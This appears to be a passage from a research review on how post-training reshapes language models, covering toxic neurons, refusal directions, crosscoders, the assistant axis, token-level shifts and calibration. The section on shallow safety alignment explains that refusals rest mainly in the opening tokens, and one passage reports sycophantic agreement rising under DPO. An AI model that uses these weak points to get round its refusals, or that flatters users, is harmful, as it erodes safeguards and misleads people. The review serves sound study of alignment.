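Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term in DPO's objective keeps the changes small and spread out. They contrast their result with a study by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mostly added "wrappers" in late layers. Such fine-tuning normally has no KL term. But the KL term may not be the main reason, since removing it from the GRPO runs in the previous section barely affected how many weights stayed the same.

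DPO suppressed the toxic behaviour but left the toxic vectors in place, so Lee and colleagues were able to return the model to its original level of toxicity.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

If DPO worked mainly by silencing toxic neurons, silencing those neurons alone should have nearly the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on four pretrained models, using the same preference pairs. They ran each pretrained model with the coefficients of its 256 most toxic neurons fixed at their average values after DPO. This technique, called activation patching, isolates the contribution of the chosen neurons.

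The table shows toxicity scores on the same 1,199 prompts. The scores come from a different automatic classifier, so GPT-2's starting value isn't the same as before.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
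| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the toxic neurons achieved between 2.5 percent (Gemma) and 24 percent (GPT-2) of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Patching only the neurons whose value vectors visibly promote toxic words achieved less than 2 percent in each of the three larger models.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts in all the MLP layers. After DPO, 52 to 58 percent of neurons contributed less along the toxic direction than before, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points along the toxic direction or against it, and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before DPO. Coefficients fell in the two groups whose vectors point along the toxic direction and rose in the two groups whose vectors point against it. Both changes reduce toxicity.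 For example, a vector that points along the toxic direction adds less toxicity if its coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.45. A vector that points against it adds a little toxicity when its coefficient is −0.10, and adds less if the coefficient rises to −0.08.

Patching all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. The groups are defined by two signs, which allow only four combinations, so together they contain every neuron that became less toxic. Patching them leaves out the neurons that became more toxic, which is probably why it could reduce toxicity more than DPO did. The result is therefore good evidence that the effect is spread very widely, but not that the network contains four special mechanisms.

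In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues edited the pretrained models without using the trained ones. They changed the coefficients of 55 percent of each model's neurons by 1 percent, down or up depending on the direction of the neuron's value vector. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and produced a lower one in the other three models. It did some damage to the text, since the continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the real ones than DPO's did.

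The offset that Lee and colleagues found may well be real, even if it does not work mainly by turning off toxic neurons. It slightly changes the input of every later neuron and can also lower the logits of toxic words directly.

Both studies measured toxicity along a single direction. When Yang and colleagues measured it along three directions in GPT-2, many value vectors counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, and the grouping was no longer clear.

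Such an offset is less likely in ordinary preference training. *MetaSteer* (2026) also describes DPO's effect as a roughly fixed vector added to the final hidden state, but notes that the algebra doesn't guarantee this. For one pair of next tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is $(e_+ - e_-) \cdot s$, where $s$ is the final residual stream vector, so the gap widens fastest when $s$ moves along $e_+ - e_-$. That direction is different for another pair of tokens. Every preference pair in the toxicity data had the same contrast, which favours a common offset, whereas human preference data may reward a correct date in one pair and a warmer tone in the next.

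### Facts, truth and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied what happens to abilities that developers want to keep, rather than behaviours they want to remove, such as toxicity. They mainly compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their finished chat versions and with versions that had been through SFT only. Their results concern post-training as a whole, not RLHF alone. Even comparing the SFT and chat versions doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. For Llama, the SFT version came from the Tülu 3 project and the chat version from Meta, so their post-training data differed from the start.

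Du and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model handles a fact. They gave the model a few worked examples, followed by a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", which it had to label TRUE or FALSE. They recorded the residual stream at every layer and token for this statement and for a false one that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then ran the false statement again, replacing the vector at one layer and token with the corresponding vector from the true statement. If the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE, that layer and token carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every layer and token to map the important locations.

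For the Llama models, the base model's map had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.998 with the maps of the SFT and chat versions on seven sets of statements. In all seven, the important vectors were at the subject, the object and the last token. One set came from the SFT data, so the agreement extends to facts included in post-training.

The correlations somewhat overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so much of the agreement comes from locations with little effect. On two of the seven sets, the effect at at least one location differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also shows where a fact is present in the activations while the model processes a sentence, but the weights may store it elsewhere.

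Du and colleagues then moved vectors between the base and post-trained models. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but transfers in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the base model's way of representing facts and added something the base model can't use.

The difference-in-means method looks for a direction instead of a location. Averaging the hidden vectors $h(s)$ over a set $T$ of true statements and a set $F$ of false ones, then subtracting, gives

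$$t = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} h(s)$$

What the true and false statements share cancels out, leaving the average difference between them. The dot product of a new statement's vector with $t$ then tests whether the model treats the statement as true.

This truthfulness direction was nearly the same in the base, SFT and chat versions of Llama. A probe built from the base model classified the chat model's vectors correctly 81 to 99 percent of the time, always within four points of a probe built from the chat model. Adding the base model's direction to the chat model's activations, or subtracting it, switched answers between TRUE and FALSE about as well as the chat model's own direction did. These tests cover short, unambiguous statements. A model can still represent accurately which statements are true but learn to output false ones, for example if raters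 reward agreement with the user.

The last comparison concerned confidence. Chat models often assign different probabilities to their answers than their base models do and are overconfident. One possible cause is a small set of entropy neurons in the last MLP layer, which have large value vectors that hardly favour any token over another. When one of these neurons fires, it makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything back and the gaps between logits narrow. This lowers the model's confidence without changing its ranking of the tokens.

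Du and colleagues identified ten entropy neurons in each model and found largely the same ones, with similar weights, before and after post-training. They conclude that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. This evidence is weaker than that for the other results, because they compared the neurons' weights and not how strongly the neurons fired. In the toxicity case, the value vectors stayed the same while their coefficients changed.

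### Refusal

Refusal of harmful requests was the clearest exception to this pattern. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and chat versions.

They also tested whether adding a direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests. The table shows how many of 100 such requests each version of Llama 3.1 8B refused.

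| Model tested | Nothing added | Base direction | SFT direction | Chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
| Chat | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The base direction worked quite well in the SFT model but hardly at all in the chat model, and it had almost no influence on either model's refusals of harmful requests. The SFT direction did work in the chat model, although different teams had trained the two models on different data. Du and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that a chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model. So the base model's later layers can apparently turn that direction into a refusal, and post-training may mostly have changed which requests produce the direction.

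The low similarity may also have a simpler explanation. The method compares harmful with harmless requests, and the base model refused only 21 percent of the harmful ones. Its "refusal direction" may therefore mostly reflect the difference in topic, whereas in a chat model the same calculation also captures the decision to refuse.

Checkpoints saved between the stages of training show when the refusal direction appears. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows an OLMo model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The base model rarely refused, and its direction had a negligible effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of the selected harmful requests, and the direction measurably influenced refusals. That influence was much larger in the later checkpoints, but the direction remained closely aligned with the SFT version. This suggests that DPO and RLVR strengthened a mechanism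 that SFT had set up. The paper cautions that the stages also differ in data and length of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trains the same starting models with different methods instead of following one model through successive stages. It compares SFT, a variant called Ra-SFT, and the preference method ORPO in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other methods'. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to Ra-SFT's, so switching from SFT to preference training changed the direction less than switching to the other kind of SFT. ORPO may have stayed close to SFT partly because its loss is the ordinary SFT loss plus a preference term.

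### What the preference stage adds

Studies of other abilities also find the largest internal change at SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether OLMo 2 7B keeps track of information given earlier in the prompt. A probe that reads this information from the activations was right 79 percent of the time in the base model and 95 percent after SFT, then stayed at about that level through DPO and RLVR. The base model failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 answers, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

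In the same study, an OLMo 3 model's recall accuracy on a harder version of the test fell from 59 to 51 percent over 2,400 steps of GRPO on programming problems, but the probe's accuracy showed no trend. The model may have kept the information but used it less, though the lack of a detectable trend doesn't rule out some loss.

The DPO stage can still change behaviour a great deal. In OLMo 3 7B, sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with a user's claims, more than doubled at DPO and persisted through RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Human raters can't have caused this directly, since language models generated and ranked nearly all of the preference pairs. In about half of the pairs, the chosen answer was the one from the larger model.

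Preference training doesn't reliably erase what SFT taught. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks unintended habits that the Tülu 3 models learned from particular parts of the SFT data. Some habits grew stronger during DPO and RLVR and others grew weaker, in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but they generally didn't disappear.

Differences between base models can also stay hidden until the preference stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differed only in the last part of pretraining. After the same SFT, they scored within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. After the same DPO, their refusal rates diverged clearly, and the version that had seen safety-related text at the end of pretraining refused harmful requests most consistently. The study measured only behaviour, but its results imply that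 the models still differed internally after SFT in ways that the tests at that stage didn't detect.

### Comparing two models with a shared dictionary

The studies so far look for something chosen in advance, such as toxicity or refusal. Model diffing tries to list the differences between two models without choosing beforehand what to look for. It builds on sparse autoencoders, which split each activation vector into a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) points out that turning a feature up or down can also change the model's behaviour, and uses such features to study preference training.

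An autoencoder trained on a base model can often reconstruct the activations of its chat version too, as Kissane and colleagues found in another study that Du and colleagues cite. This suggests that most features survive post-training. To find the exceptions, researchers use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. It reads the two models' activations for the same text and computes a single coefficient $f_j$ for each feature. It then reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own version of the feature's direction:

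$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's directions in the base and chat models have about the same length, the two models share the feature. If the base direction has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these features only appear to be chat-only. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. The standard loss includes a penalty proportional to $f_j$ times the summed lengths of the two directions. The penalty makes the crosscoder use few features, but it also causes two kinds of error.

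Complete shrinkage is one way a crosscoder can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its coefficient is 1, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. For the base model, the crosscoder minimises $(0.3 - d)^2 + 0.6\,d$, so the best length $d$ is zero. For the chat model, it minimises $(1 - d)^2 + 0.6\,d$, so the best length is 0.7.

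The other is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has two directions, or with separate chat-only and base-only features. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't discourage the duplicate. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with identical directions.

They detected both errors by checking how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 such features in the standard crosscoder failed the test. A different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch, largely solved the problem. It has no penalty on length, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero, and because the number of features is fixed, a duplicate takes a place that another feature could use.

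The remaining chat-only features are easy to interpret. Some respond to different grounds for refusing, such as requests for harmful instructions or statements that stereotype a group. Others respond to false claims by the user, missing information, or the length of answer the user wants. One responds to questions about personal experience, and activated nearly four times as strongly for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?"

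To test whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. For the second to tenth tokens of an answer, the half of the features most specific to chat closed 50 percent of the gap, while the other half closed only 6 percent. The entire dictionary closed 78 percent. Over full answers, it closed only 59 percent, and the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as its reconstruction.

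About 40 percent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the chat template's tokens, which separate the user's turn from the answer. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific features. Much of the difference between the two models therefore seems to arise at these tokens.

A chat-only feature may be a direction the base model already had. The crosscoder uses one coefficient for both models, so it can't directly represent a direction that both have but that responds to different text in each. Such a direction could show up as chat-only. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 changed in roughly this way, keeping their vectors but firing on different inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new direction from an existing one that responds to different text.

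Their results also cover all of Gemma's chat training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) examines SFT and reinforcement learning separately, training one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT version, and another on the base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. In both cases most features were shared and strongly model-specific ones were rare, but the distribution of those rare features differed between SFT and reinforcement learning. The study identifies them by relative length, the measure that proved misleading under the standard loss.

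### Tracing the assistant back to the base model

Chat models answer as a character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character in the activations of three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as lawyer and ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the residual stream in a middle layer over the tokens of the remaining answers. This gave one vector for each role, or two if the model played the role fully in some answers and partly in others.

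Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation in these vectors. The main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as analysts and reviewers, and it ordered the roles almost identically in all three models. The models' normal answers were near the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average vector for these normal answers minus the average vector for the fully played roles, which is another difference in means.

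Part of this structure exists before post-training. When the Gemma 2 27B base model processed answers written by its chat version, the main directions of variation were nearly the same as in the chat version. On its own, this shows only that the base model distinguishes these kinds of text, not that it would write as an assistant.

Lu and colleagues found better evidence in a steering experiment. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' activations while the base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The completions then described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

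The base models' completions described helpful people, not an AI. Lu and colleagues infer that the chat models' assistant draws mainly on human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training adds further associations, including being an AI. They compared base models only with finished chat models, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT or preference training adds these associations.

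The other characters also remain available. In long simulated conversations, the chat models stayed near the assistant end when discussing programming or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. Qwen 3 32B was more likely to comply with a harmful request when its previous answer was further from the assistant end, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and depended on the role. Keeping the activations from falling below their typical level on the axis reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama when prompts assigned a dangerous role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

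## What changes in the text the model produces?

It is hard to learn much by directly comparing a base model's answer with its chat version's, because a single different token near the start changes the context for everything after it. Researchers therefore give both models the same prefix and compare only their probabilities for the next token. They usually take an answer the chat model wrote and repeat this comparison at every position.

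### Two models, one prefix

One common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, from their midpoint $M$:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average as they could with plain KL divergence.

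Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the trained model answers "The capital of France is Paris." For the first token, the base model gives "What" 0.50, "The" 0.30 and "Paris" 0.20, because another quiz question is a likely continuation. The trained model gives them 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.23 nats. After "The capital of France is", the base model gives "Paris" 0.95 and the trained model gives it 0.99. In both cases one other word has the remaining probability, and the divergence is 0.007 nats. In this example, training changes how the answer starts but barely changes the probability of "Paris" once the sentence reaches that point.

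*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler measure, which is where the base model ranks each token that the chat model wrote. A position is unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. In the example, "The" is marginal and "Paris" is unshifted.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" (Lin et al., 2023) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. Given the chat model's preceding text, the base model ranked 77.7 percent of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2 percent in its top three. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the start of "Remember". In one answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's for the breed's name and most details of its size. The base model could write the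 answer itself once the text began "Thank you for asking! The".

The shifts also became smaller as the answers went on, partly because of the method. By the fiftieth token, the prefix already shows the topic, tone and format, and a base model is good at continuing text in an established style. The high agreement therefore describes how the base model continues a chat model's answer, not how it would answer the question by itself. If every position were independent, a base model with 77.7 percent agreement would reproduce 20 tokens in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

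The result is also weak evidence about RLHF in particular. Lin and colleagues examined three pairs of models, and only Llama 2's chat version had been trained with RLHF. The other two tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, had only SFT. In all three pairs, roughly 5 to 8 percent of tokens were shifted, and the most frequently shifted words were similar, so SFT can apparently produce most of this pattern without preference training.

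*Nudging* (2024) compares base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, and finds that they disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, meaning that it gives its top token a low probability. The gradient formulas offer a reason. If the base model already gives the desired token a probability of 0.999, the push on that token's logit is only 0.001 of full strength. *Nudging* also uses this pattern to steer the base model towards chat-like answers without changing its weights, by inserting a chat model's tokens at the uncertain positions.

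### Reinforcement learning shifts fewer positions than SFT

Later studies applied the same comparison to RLVR. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise faster, and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. The researchers measured the divergence on the trained models' answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

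The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions under DAPO and at more than 98 percent under SimpleRL. This measurement covered only tokens likely enough for the sampling program to choose, so it misses changes among very unlikely ones, but estimates over the full vocabulary gave similar results.

On average, divergence was highest near the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers, however, had large shifts scattered throughout. The shifted tokens included many ordinary words. "The" was among the most frequent, although the two models agreed on most occurrences of it. A list of affected words therefore describes what RLVR changes poorly, because the same word can matter much more in one sentence than in another.

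When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model with SFT, far more positions shifted, and the divergence stayed high throughout the answer. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used Lin and colleagues' categories to make a similar comparison between models trained with either SFT or GRPO on reasoning problems derived from computer programs. The table also includes the earlier Llama 2 result.

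| Training | Base model's first choice | Second or third | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat (SFT and RLHF) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

In the last two rows, the "base model" is the model that training started from, either a Qwen3 chat model or a model distilled from DeepSeek R1. These models had already been post-trained, so the rows show the effect of one more stage. After SFT, the shifted tokens included words typical of the training problems' style, such as "requested" and "allowed". After GRPO, they were more often words like "count", "sum" and "operation".

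Besides having a different objective, SFT ran for about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while GRPO ran for 190 steps at $1 \times 10^{-6}$, so SFT had more opportunity to move the model. GRPO still improved the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's average score on general reasoning tests more, despite the smaller shift. The score rose from 60.2 to 63.8 with GRPO and to 61.7 with SFT.

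Models that write long reasoning texts depart from Lin and colleagues' pattern in another way. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen models over answers written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. After the opening, the small chat model's first choice differed from the reasoning model's token about 20 percent of the time, rising to about 30 percent as the answer grew longer. Disagreement was highest at the start of each sentence, at around 40 percent, and fell to about 15 percent within a few tokens. The tokens they disagreed on were typically words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The difference in size can't explain most of the disagreement, because a small reasoning model trained on similar data agreed with the large one throughout.

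### Swapping a few tokens

A small number of shifted positions could still account for all or none of the improvement. To find out which, Meng and colleagues had two models write an answer together. One model supplied each token by default, but the other supplied it wherever their next-token distributions diverged by more than a set threshold.

The table shows the results for AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers per problem. The counts exclude cases where the other model supplied the same token.

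| Training method | Default writer | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Replacing about one token in 26 was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, and replacing one in 20 erased SimpleRL's gain. The results for AIME 2025 were similar. With 13 swaps per answer, the base model's accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 14 percent. This was slightly above the trained model's 12.7 percent, but so small a difference means little on a test of 30 problems.

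Most of the tokens swapped in from the base model were reasonable continuations. A human reader would sometimes have found them interchangeable with the originals, but the reasoning that followed went wrong more often. When the researchers capped the number of swaps and let the default model write the rest alone, accuracy changed gradually as they raised the cap, and no single token was decisive.

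Part of this result follows from the design, because a mixture that takes the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree must approach the trained model's accuracy as the threshold falls. The finding is how few tokens that takes. Choosing the positions requires running the trained model at every step, so the experiment doesn't provide a short list of edits that someone could have made to the base model's text in advance.

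### When training promotes unlikely tokens

Even where the distributions diverged strongly, the trained model's preferred token was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three at over 80 percent of such positions under DAPO and over 90 percent under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5 percent of these preferred tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and under SimpleRL almost none did.

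The policy gradient favours this outcome because it can reinforce only tokens that the model samples. PPO's clipping makes it even harder for a rare token to become likely. If each batch multiplied a token's probability by 1.2, the usual limit, going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 34 batches. With DAPO's limit of 1.28, it would take about 25.

A different weighting of the samples can change the pattern. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, modify GRPO by running the model twice on each of its own answers, once normally and once with a correct solution added to the prompt. For answers that turn out to be correct, they multiply a token's advantage by roughly

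$$w = \frac{P_{\text{normal}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{informed}}(y_t)}$$

within set limits. A token with probability 0.3 in the normal run and 0.2 in the informed run counts one and a half times as much.

Kim and colleagues' analysis shows why this favours unusual choices. If the added solution gave the model no information except that its answer would be correct, Bayes' rule would make the weight $w$ equal to the average chance of success at that point divided by the chance of success after choosing this token. A token that leads to a correct answer a quarter of the time, where the average is half, would get double weight. When a token that usually leads to failure leads to success, the method therefore gives it extra reinforcement. They found that the weight has to exclude wrong answers, because training collapsed around step 40 when they applied it to those as well.

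A repeat of the token comparison covered 30 problems that the base model rarely solved. At positions where the trained and base models' predictions differed strongly, GRPO kept about 80 percent of the base model's leading candidates, while the new method kept only about half of the top 20. Under the new method, tokens with a base probability below 0.001 became the first choice more than ten times as often as under GRPO. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rose from 9.6 percent to 15.0 percent with GRPO and to 22.5 percent with the new method. Reinforcement learning can therefore move a model away from the base model's likely tokens, even though common RLVR recipes keep to them.

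### How far into an answer safety training reaches

The concentration of changes near the start of a response matters most for refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize," and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable."

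A base model needs little more than the opening words to produce a refusal. Pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For pretrained Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had learned from ordinary documents that text beginning with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

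Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few tokens of its answers. To test for this, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of base and chat models on harmful answers that another model had written. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. If a chat model gets past the first few tokens of a harmful answer, its predictions are close to those of its base model, and it is much more likely to continue with harmful text.

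Both SFT and RLHF encourage the model to refuse at the start of an answer rather than partway through. In SFT, the model copies examples, and people don't normally write answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes. If the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, it already gets a high reward, and the later parts of harmful answers receive almost no training signal.

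Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect further into the response by adding training examples that start with a harmful answer and then change to a refusal. The resulting model differed more from the base model at later positions and was often harder to push into harmful answers.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) approach the problem by ordering the training data from easy preference pairs to hard ones. They used DPO to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. Training had three stages, and after each stage the current policy became the new reference model. They report that the effect of this training extended beyond the first few tokens, and that the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts was on average 13.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary DPO.

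Replacing the reference model at each stage may explain part of the gain. The penalty then covers only the policy's drift since the last replacement, rather than its whole drift from the starting point, so the same $\beta$ permits more total movement. The team trained only small adapters, so training the full model might give different results.

A model's hidden vectors may also distinguish harmful text from harmless text without this changing what the model writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) trains a probe to detect harmfulness from these vectors as the model writes. The signal is weak at the answer's own tokens. But if the program inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through the answer, the vectors at those tokens clearly separate harmful from harmless text, and the separation grows as the answer gets longer. This fits the earlier finding that much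 of the difference between Gemma and its chat version arises at template tokens. In a normal conversation, these tokens occur only before the answer, when the only harmful text to detect is the request.

### Why reward training can make a model overconfident

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. A reward for correct answers gives the model a different incentive.

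Take a kind of question where the evidence supports answer A 70 percent of the time and answer B otherwise, and let $q$ be the model's probability of answering A. The expected next-token loss and the expected pass-or-fail reward are

$$L = -0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q), \qquad R = 0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, but the reward keeps rising until $q = 1$, where the model is certain of an answer that is wrong 30 percent of the time. A KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove it. If the reference model is calibrated, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.84 with $\beta = 0.5$, and almost exactly 1 with $\beta = 0.02$, the value InstructGPT uses. A learned reward model has the same effect if it gives higher scores to answers that are more likely to be correct.

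The best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. This comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the increase RLHF caused. Newer chat models are still overconfident, and Du and colleagues didn't find the cause when they compared entropy neurons in 2025.

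SFT can also harm calibration, for a different reason. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but now trains the model to match the frequencies in the example answers. If the people who wrote the examples knew the answers and stated them plainly, the model learns to state answers plainly even when its own knowledge is uncertain. Training for several passes on one answer per question makes this worse, because the loss keeps falling as that answer's probability approaches 1.

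Newer token-level measurements show the rise in confidence. In Meng and colleagues' SFT run, the distributions at shifted positions had much lower entropy than the base model's. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. A model that has become more accurate should also be more confident, so low entropy alone doesn't prove that calibration got worse.

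The incentive disappears if the reward also scores the model's stated confidence. If the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, the expected penalty in the example is $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$.

### Where the variety goes

Loss of variety and poor calibration have related causes, but they are separate problems. A model can be well calibrated on factual questions and still tell nearly the same story every time.

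Kirk and colleagues separated the effects of preference training and SFT in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models, but their outputs were significantly less diverse on a range of measures. Learning the chat format can't explain this loss of diversity, because the SFT models had learned it too.

The objective only partly explains this. Without a KL penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. With a penalty, variety can rise or fall. In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model's probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.65. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy's entropy is 0.97, because the reward is higher for answers that were rare under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.02$ it is almost zero. A weak penalty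 turns even small differences in score into near certainty, including differences that come only from the reward model's errors.

Training on the model's own samples also favours whichever good answer is already more common, as in the earlier example with two correct answers. Kim and colleagues describe this concentration on already preferred solutions as a persistent failure of RLVR. SFT doesn't have this feedback loop, because its examples stay the same however the model changes. It narrows the output towards the variety in its dataset, and a set of similarly written chat answers varies much less than the web.

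PPO's upper clipping limit also reduces the variety of the text. With a limit of 1.2, clipping can't affect increases to a token that already has a probability of 0.9, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The limit therefore affects only less likely tokens. Meng and colleagues compared two DAPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that used the same data and reward but different upper limits. At positions where the trained model diverged strongly from the base model, the run with a limit of 1.2 ended with lower entropy than the run with 1.28. That difference came from the algorithm rather than from anyone's preferences.

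## Does the training add abilities or select among those already there?

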